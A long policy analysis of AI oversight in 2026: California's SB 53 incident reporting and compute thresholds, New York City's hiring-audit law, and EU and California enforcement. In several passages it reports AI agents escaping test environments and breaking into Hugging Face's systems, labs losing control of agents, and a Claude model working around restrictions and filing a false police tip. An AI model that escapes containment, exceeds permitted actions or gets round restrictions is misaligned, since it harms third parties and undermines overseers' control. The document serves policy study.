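| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The change to the rule on stolen weights defeats much of the purpose of reporting incidents, which is to warn the authorities before harm occurs. A developer that discovers a theft now has no duty under the act to tell the state until somebody is hurt, and by then the thieves may have passed on copies. The 24-hour deadline doesn't help, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Only one of the act's four kinds of incident can occur without actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, and the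 deception must materially increase catastrophic risk.

The restriction to models above 10^26 operations excludes the same companies' smaller models, including any distilled from their largest ones. The act encourages developers to report incidents with these smaller models but does not require it.

Wiener's supporters could reply that a narrow law is better than a broad bill that the governor vetoes, as he did SB 1047. Covering fewer kinds of incident also gives a small staff fewer reports to read. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the narrower bill, but two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it. But removing some of the provisions saved little work. For example, thefts of frontier weights should be rare, so a duty to report all of them would add little work.

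The legislature also recognised a gap that it left open. It found in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. The July version would have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal promptly after concluding that such developers had become dangerous. The enacted version gives nobody that task. The Department of Technology's yearly review is supposed to keep the definitions fitted to models and developers "at the frontier", so the department could follow its instructions closely and recommend a higher threshold even as models below it became more dangerous.

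### New York City's hiring law

California's duty was too new in 2025 to show how companies would respond to it. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, has a longer record. It requires employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to hire an independent auditor every year to test the software for bias by sex and race. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell applicants that they use the software.

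The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a very low ratio complies as long as it publishes the figure.

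*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether employers were publishing audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for them as a job-seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The sample of 391 employers came mostly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs. The students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

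Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so these figures don't show that 95 per cent broke it. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person. Two companies could therefore use the same program and only one would be covered. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, has judged itself exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

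Some employers probably had audits and kept them private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many hiring tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This would be rational, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, while publishing a bad ratio could help applicants win a much larger sum in a discrimination suit.

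By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 audit reports, which covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all of it would fall under the law.

### The agency that waited for complaints

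New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to enforce the law, and had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, reports two complaints in two years.

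In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work over the two years to June 2025. It called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors had phoned 311, the city's helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, but the department still told the auditors that there was no evidence of widespread breaches.

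The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditors' independence and the data they used. Some of the 17 might turn out not to be violations after a full investigation, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The department had taken the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its check covered only employers that had published something and left out the much larger number that had published nothing.

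A complaint about a faulty audit would have had to get through both steps. If a quarter of complaints reached the department and its staff recognised one violation in 17, about 1.5 per cent of valid complaints would have led to a finding. The estimate is crude because it combines two small tests of different things, but an enforcement system with two weak steps in a row can catch very little.

A lack of expertise explains only part of this. DLA Piper notes that the department had a formal workbook for reviewing cases and could have consulted the city's technology office, but used neither when judging potential violations. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no authority to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could but rarely did. The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full, including better handling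 of complaints. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

The department changed course after a new mayor took office. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), described a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The city could change course without passing Local Law 144 again, whereas a new president who wanted to restore the federal reports would have to issue a new order and restart the rulemaking.

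### Disclosure without an active regulator

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that these laws can work even when the agency does nothing, because other people read what companies publish. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that in New York, applicants were supposed to look up an employer's audit and avoid companies with biased software, which would push employers towards fairer tools. Journalists could expose bad results, investors could demand changes, and lawyers could use the figures in court.

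Some evidence supports this. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers had stopped using the software even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Outsiders also did much of the monitoring, and the department relied on their lists. But an employer that drops the software goes back to human reviewers, whose biases no law requires it to measure or disclose, so applicants may not be better off.

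Relying on applicants worked badly. Trained students often failed to find an audit or notice within half an hour, and none of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Some companies also replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which made it hard for journalists or researchers to track changes.

The threat of lawsuits may have discouraged disclosure. Local Law 144 does not let applicants sue an employer for failing to publish, but other laws let them sue for discrimination, and an unfavourable audit would be useful evidence. This threat gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason to publish nothing. Courts can add pressure to disclose only if somebody first checks who has failed to do so, which is the regulator's job.

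Outside pressure is more likely to work on the public half of California's law. Only a handful of companies train models above 10^26 operations, so a few journalists or researchers could read every framework and compare it with what the company does. Investors in those companies also have an interest in whether the two match. The act also protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, so officials can learn of some problems that a company has not reported.

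The act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law because a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit. But this also prevents journalists, investors and lawyers from seeing the reports and responding to them. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the incidents.

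## 2026: frontier models trained below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents only with models above 10^26, so it would not have required Anthropic to tell the state about an accident with most of its new models.

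### What McCandlish disclosed and what he left out

Developers usually keep these figures from their competitors. McCandlish accepted that publishing them had a downside for Anthropic but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. He wrote that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude needs. He also wrote that much recent progress had come from better algorithms, and that as AI systems do more of the research on them, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

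He did not name the models below the threshold or give a total for any of them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reported a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage after pre-training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. Two other questions about the count remain open.

Distillation matters more. If Anthropic trained a smaller model partly on the output of a larger one, the smaller model's total would probably not include the larger model's compute. Some of the compute reduction that McCandlish credits to better algorithms would then have come from a large run that Anthropic counted elsewhere. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov suspects that at least one of the 2026 models began this way.

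The other question is how Anthropic counted training compute. The Frontier Model Forum's principles let a developer estimate compute by multiplying the time its chips ran by their peak speed, but a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's older chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio for its new Rubin chips at 4.4. A developer that used the wrong format's speed could be off by that factor, enough to move a model across the threshold.

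Nesov also notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed 10^26, and thinks they do. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks several of them were below 10^26. A regulator who relied on careful outside estimates would have made the same mistake.

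The claim about algorithms has some independent support. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Loss falls with extra compute as well as with better methods, so the data cannot separate the two, but nobody has suggested that OpenAI's compute budget also began growing seven times as fast that month.

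### How long the number lasted

If efficiency rises threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when the White House chose that number, would have taken fewer than 10^25 by the start of 2026. McCandlish's disclosure is consistent with that rate but does not confirm it, because he did not say how much compute any fixed capability now takes.

The disclosure does contradict a different forecast from 2024. Heim and Koessler expected compute budgets to grow so quickly that a model near the threshold would soon have successors far above it. The best models of 2023 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Fourfold annual growth for three years would bring that to about 1.3 × 10^27 by late 2026, and some developers may have kept pace. Most of the new Claude models used less than a tenth of that amount. Analysts had expected copies of older models to fall below the threshold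 while the newest models stayed above it.

The threshold was meant to single out a new generation of models, but by July 2024 it had apparently caught none. By some point in 2026, frontier models were appearing below it. It therefore worked as intended for less than two and a half years. McCandlish did not say whether earlier frontier models were also below it, and if they were, the period was shorter still. California wrote the number into law in September 2025, between 3 and 14 months before it stopped working as intended. The first review that SB 53 requires is not due until January 2027.

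### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of the test but not to leave it or attack another company, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI then made the incident public, and California's attorney general sued the company in November, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports.

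Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), none of these events triggered SB 53. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local). He may have meant the compute threshold, or that the incident was not serious enough.

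SB 53 sets both conditions, and an event must meet each of them before a developer has to report it.

The compute condition is that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish writes that reliance on this threshold left the incident outside the rules. But he also says that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so he has no first-hand knowledge of how much compute OpenAI used. A model still in training might also be below 10^26 operations when it causes trouble and above it a month later.

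The event must also count as a critical safety incident. There are no reports that the hack hurt anybody, so the only type that could apply is the one that requires no actual harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Escaping from a test might qualify, but the deception must also materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Hugging Face stopped the break-in by itself, and the incident fell far short of the act's catastrophe threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

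The second condition alone meant that OpenAI had no duty to report, however much compute its models used. The first may also have excluded the incident, but confirming that would require OpenAI's training compute totals. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore probably not have made the incident reportable unless the legislature also widened the definition.

In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin notes that OpenAI had once opposed the law and was the first major developer to ask for changes to it. The changes would fix the definition, but the law would still apply only to "frontier" models, so the compute threshold could still exclude some of them.

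In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Senator Wiener argues that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. But SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold and also required a training cost of more than $100 million. If the compute threshold was an obstacle in the Hugging Face case, it would have been one under SB 1047 too.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, and the EU also defines an incident differently, so comparing the two laws doesn't show which difference mattered.

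The missed report matters more if SB 53 is meant to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out the law, describes the act as a way to make companies disclose what they learn, because lawmakers do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. A later legislature would want evidence of a test that ended in an attack on another company, and California got it only because OpenAI and outside investigators chose to publish it.

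On 18 November California published a review of its AI safety laws. The governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Testing during training would cover models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face before their release.

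### Anthropic's 10^25 and the case against it

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently and so would have more models between the two thresholds. Limiting the rule to large developers is meant to spare small firms, and companies that sell in Europe already face duties at 10^25.

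The proposed lower threshold has the same weakness as the original, because developers can get under it as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a frontier model now takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train. If efficiency triples each year, then about 18 months from now a developer could train an equally capable model with less than 10^25. Congress or a state legislature might need most of that time to pass the bill.

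David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is much too low. In October he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that leading models take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the threshold. He also argued that fixed compliance costs would favour the companies already in the lead (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026), much as Kapoor and Narayanan had argued against licences.

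Compute prices support Sacks on one point. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. If the compute a dollar buys has continued to double every 2.1 years, such a run now costs about $3 million, which many start-ups can afford. Sacks's claim of a hundredfold gap looks weaker after McCandlish's disclosure four days later, because the frontier also includes models trained with less than ten times the compute set by the proposed threshold.

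The size condition should resolve much of the objection, but only if the cutoff is high enough and rises as the market grows. SB 53 counts a developer as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million. If a federal bill set a similar figure and never raised it, more firms would come into scope as the industry grew, which may be what Sacks means by "eventually".

The condition also has a drawback that neither side emphasises. As a given capability becomes cheaper, the developers who reach it will increasingly be small, so exempting them answers Sacks but gives up much of the reason for lowering the threshold.

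### Other ways to decide who is covered

The table applies several possible rules to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. In one case the developer has yearly revenue of $1 billion, and in the other it is a start-up with $50 million.

| Rule | Example | Developer with $1 billion | Start-up with $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | SB 53's incident reports | Not covered | Not covered |
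| More than 10^25 operations and a large developer | Anthropic's proposal | Covered | Not covered |
| Training cost above $100 million | One condition in SB 1047 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Company revenue above $500 million | One condition in SB 53, used alone | Covered | Not covered |
| Dangerous capability in tests | McCandlish wants rules to consider capabilities | Covered if the tests find it | Covered if the tests find it |
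| Every developer | California's November review, for its baseline standards | Covered | Covered |

A threshold based on the cost of a training run does worst. On the assumptions above, the example model cost about $16 million to train, and that price is falling. A threshold on a company's total spending would be more useful, because a developer that can train each model for less may train more of them, so its total budget need not fall when algorithms improve.

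Revenue has the same advantage, and auditors already check it. A company-wide rule would also cover small models, internal models and models the company has not finished training. California came close to this in 2025, when an earlier version of SB 53 would have required covered developers to report incidents with any of their foundation models. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a revenue threshold would miss a well-funded laboratory that has not started selling anything.

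Capability is closer to what legislators care about, but they would need an agreed way to measure it. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss to help pace development. Each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, the organisation that analysed OpenAI's data, who thought loss a much better guide than compute alone because so much of the progress comes from efficiency.

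Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss curve and warned that loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pre-training but does not reflect reinforcement learning (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same. It would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

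People who want to drop compute thresholds altogether can point to the frontier models trained below the threshold in 2026. A rule that covers every developer does not go out of date when algorithms improve, and no developer can avoid it by training efficiently. California's review recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. But Transformer's argument for a first filter still applies, because a state that wants to do more than set a baseline will need some way to choose which companies to examine closely.

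A bill that California's attorney general and Senator Josh Becker introduced in December would apply to the five fastest-moving AI laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). This resembles Hooker's relative threshold, except that it ranks companies instead of models. Someone would still have to measure how fast each laboratory is moving, and the sixth-fastest would be exempt however dangerous its models were.

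### Plans that limit or reallocate compute

Some proposals go further and use compute to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and policy plans, has written two of them. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an international agreement to control the pace of frontier AI development. According to backslashN's summary of the reasoning, governments could safely let developers publish their algorithms because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use the algorithms dangerously. Development would only have to move fast enough to stay ahead of the unmonitored clusters.

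McCandlish's disclosure shrinks that safety margin. At the speed of the Nvidia A100 that Heim and Koessler use, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 10,000 processor-years, or 40,000 processors for three months. A run of 10^25 needs only 4,000 processors for the same period, which makes it much easier to hide, and newer chips reduce both figures. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as Plan A assumed, since hidden projects need less compute and better algorithms seem easier to find. Publishing the algorithms would help a hidden project too.

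Nesov replied that the relevant figure is the compute needed for the most dangerous capabilities, not for a typical frontier model. He estimated that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations to train Fable 5.0 and that methods discovered since then make training about three times more efficient, so matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations. Matching its successors would take more. Monitoring large clusters would therefore still catch anyone who tried to build the strongest models, at least until algorithms improved again. The argument rests on guesses about figures that Anthropic has not published, but it shows why a threshold can miss typical frontier models and still catch the few most capable ones.

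The group's domestic plan depends less on the size of any training run. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose that companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. That leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else, including training more capable models. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with few exceptions, so auditors would not need to decide which projects were genuinely safety research.

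An auditor could check these shares without knowing how many operations went into a particular model, so a frontier model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would not escape the rule. Efficiency gains would still weaken the limit. If a company had been using half its compute for research and training, the rule would cut that tenfold. If efficiency tripled every year, the company would regain its previous level of effective compute in a little over two years. The real delay would probably be longer, because the rule would also cut the compute researchers need for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

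Lifland and colleagues allow for this by having the government measure models' capabilities and adjust the shares in response. They suggest a combined index of capability tests, with some kept private so that companies cannot train for them. The California bill would similarly cap the share of compute that the largest laboratories can devote to self-improvement, with the Office of Emergency Services adjusting the cap every quarter. Auditors would find compliance with the bill harder to judge, because much of the work that improves a product can also help to build its successor.

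Two of the group's other options barely rely on compute. One would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier, so inspectors would check training dates instead of counting operations. The other would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and enforce a maximum, such as a 1 per cent monthly chance of an existential catastrophe. The group considers this the best regime if done well, but admits that subjective assessments leave it more exposed to an incompetent or malicious government.

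Compute remains useful to such plans despite the disclosure. Inspectors can find and count chips, so a company's total compute is much easier to verify than a model's abilities. McCandlish still calls compute an important basis of AI research. It limits how many experiments a company can run and how many copies of a model can work at once, which will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. A regulator who knows a company's total compute can tell how much the company could do, but needs other evidence to tell how dangerous its next model will be.

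## 2026: regulators asked to use their powers

In January 2026 California's attorney general gained the power to fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, and in August the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Both soon had a case to consider. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September a watchdog group accused the company of breaking the California law. By early December neither had announced a fine under its new powers, though California had taken OpenAI to court under older laws.

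### Safety rules that the developer writes

SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own safety rules and then requires it to follow them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has twice accused OpenAI of not following its rules.

The first accusation came in February, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity capability it had rated "High". According to the Midas Project's account in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that rating should have triggered safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions under OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI called the policy's wording ambiguous and told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

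In May OpenAI published the document that the law requires, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each risk, with set safeguards for each tier. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the second accusation, that OpenAI then released three models without giving a tier for any of them. These were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

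OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it said "remains the foundation" of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that this older policy does not assess loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

Anyone can check that the reports accompanying the three models contain no tiers, but OpenAI's staff may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. Whether that would satisfy the law depends on the exact wording of the promise, which OpenAI wrote. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer that has trouble keeping a specific promise can replace it with a vaguer one, so strict enforcement could make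 the next round of frameworks less informative.

The possible fines are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so OpenAI could be fined $3 million for three releases, or $12 million if a court treated each of the 12 missing tiers as a separate violation. The act counts a company as large above a certain annual revenue. The $12 million total is 2.4 per cent of that threshold, and OpenAI's revenue is many times higher than the threshold.

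### The attorney general's subpoena

Rob Bonta, the attorney general, had been preparing for cases like this. In January his office sent a cease-and-desist letter to Elon Musk's xAI over sexualised images its chatbot had generated. In February he said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

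In September Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and on 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) mentions that the office was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, but does not present the missing risk tiers as the subject of the investigation.

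OpenAI told the investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The public therefore learned the larger number because a prosecutor with general investigative powers asked for it, not through a reporting duty.

Bonta sued on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company answered the subpoenas mostly with public information and blog posts, plus redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, the state knows how often OpenAI lost control but little about what happened in most cases. OpenAI denies being uncooperative and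 says it has engaged constructively with the office.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it realised its agents had escaped only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. About 700 agents had taken part over two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escapes in the preceding weeks, even though it had assured the public that it watched such tests constantly.

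The suit's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The older laws help the state because it does not have to prove how much compute OpenAI used or show that the attack meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The state can argue that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and endangered the public.

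The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted one violation for each person OpenAI's statements misled. The state is also asking for an order to stop the practices and for any profits they produced, which could cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

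OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar escapes, so the problem is not OpenAI's alone, but that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

In 2023, Hawley proposed lawsuits as an alternative to licensing, and Marcus replied that they take too long. Bonta filed this lawsuit less than four months after the attack, but a judgment could take years.

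### Europe's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to correct a fault and impose fines, as 高 (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

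Later amendments did not change the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which began on the date in the original Act. The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028.

The Office took its first formal step on 24 August by sending requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Each was titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, thinks it was less simple than it sounds. A request is a mild measure, but the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores one or answers misleadingly.

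The Office's powers came too late for the Hugging Face attack. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Herbosch had concluded that the Act required the incident to be reported, but in July the Commission could not yet penalise a provider for failing to report it. Legislators had delayed the powers by a year to give companies time to adapt, which made compliance with the reporting duty in effect voluntary during that year.

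The Commission has also opened three reporting channels. Members of the public can complain about suspected breaches, companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work with providers can report wrongdoing confidentially. These channels could uncover things that providers leave out of their reports. But New York's experience with complaints about hiring software suggests that they help only if the public knows about them and someone has time to follow up.

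### Staff and money

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An FAA office of about the same size had failed to keep track of a single manufacturer, Boeing. If a proper evaluation takes four people three months, the unit could complete 36 a year working on nothing else. OpenAI made three releases between June and September, a rate of nine a year, and four developers releasing at that rate would use up the unit's entire capacity. These assumptions are illustrative, and the unit could limit itself to the models that worried it most, but it would have to choose them using information from the providers.

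National authorities, which are to enforce many of the Act's other rules, are also behind schedule. The Act required every member state to name a single point of contact for market supervision by August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so.

Other governments have built expertise but given it little legal force. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Almost all the bodies that evaluated models lacked the power to act on their findings. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

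A technically capable public body can give the public evidence about AI behaviour that does not come from developers. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published an account of 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was founded on voluntary agreements with developers, so it needs their consent to access models.

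California's Office of Emergency Services has the opposite combination. Developers must by law send it reports, but its main work is responding to disasters, and the quality of its review depends on the specialists it can hire. It has recruited at least one, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study of how to carry out SB 53. Of the 18 people listed as the study's writers and advisers, six have since taken new posts. One went to the Office of Emergency Services, two to Anthropic and OpenAI, and three to a research institute or a grant-maker. Six people are too few to establish a trend, but their moves fit the 2023 warnings about companies outbidding governments.

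In January 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a draft ballot initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission. Seven commissioners would register frontier companies, review their plans for preventing harm, and issue annual certifications that they could modify or revoke. They could also delay some increases in a company's AI capabilities. Among current proposals, this is one of the closest to the licensing agency that Altman described to the Senate. It would cover companies based on their size and a capability threshold set by the commission, rather than a fixed number of operations.

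The analysts expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, including hiring and retaining AI specialists. They said the figure depended on how many companies the commission regulated and how it used its authority. If the budget were $30 million and each specialist cost $300,000 in pay and overheads, it would cover at most 100 people, and fewer after paying for investigations and lawyers. A $30 million budget is small compared with the money in the industry. The initiative would let the commission charge companies up to 0.5 per cent of their Californian revenue each year, and at that maximum rate $6 billion of revenue would raise $30 million.

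Charging the industry would protect the commission from budget cuts by a hostile legislature. But the FDA came to accept weaker evidence after it began charging applicants, though the fees may not have caused this. The commission would be under less pressure to accept weaker evidence if its income did not depend on how quickly it certified companies.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its investigation found that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.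 Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But Anthropic took two months to find and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

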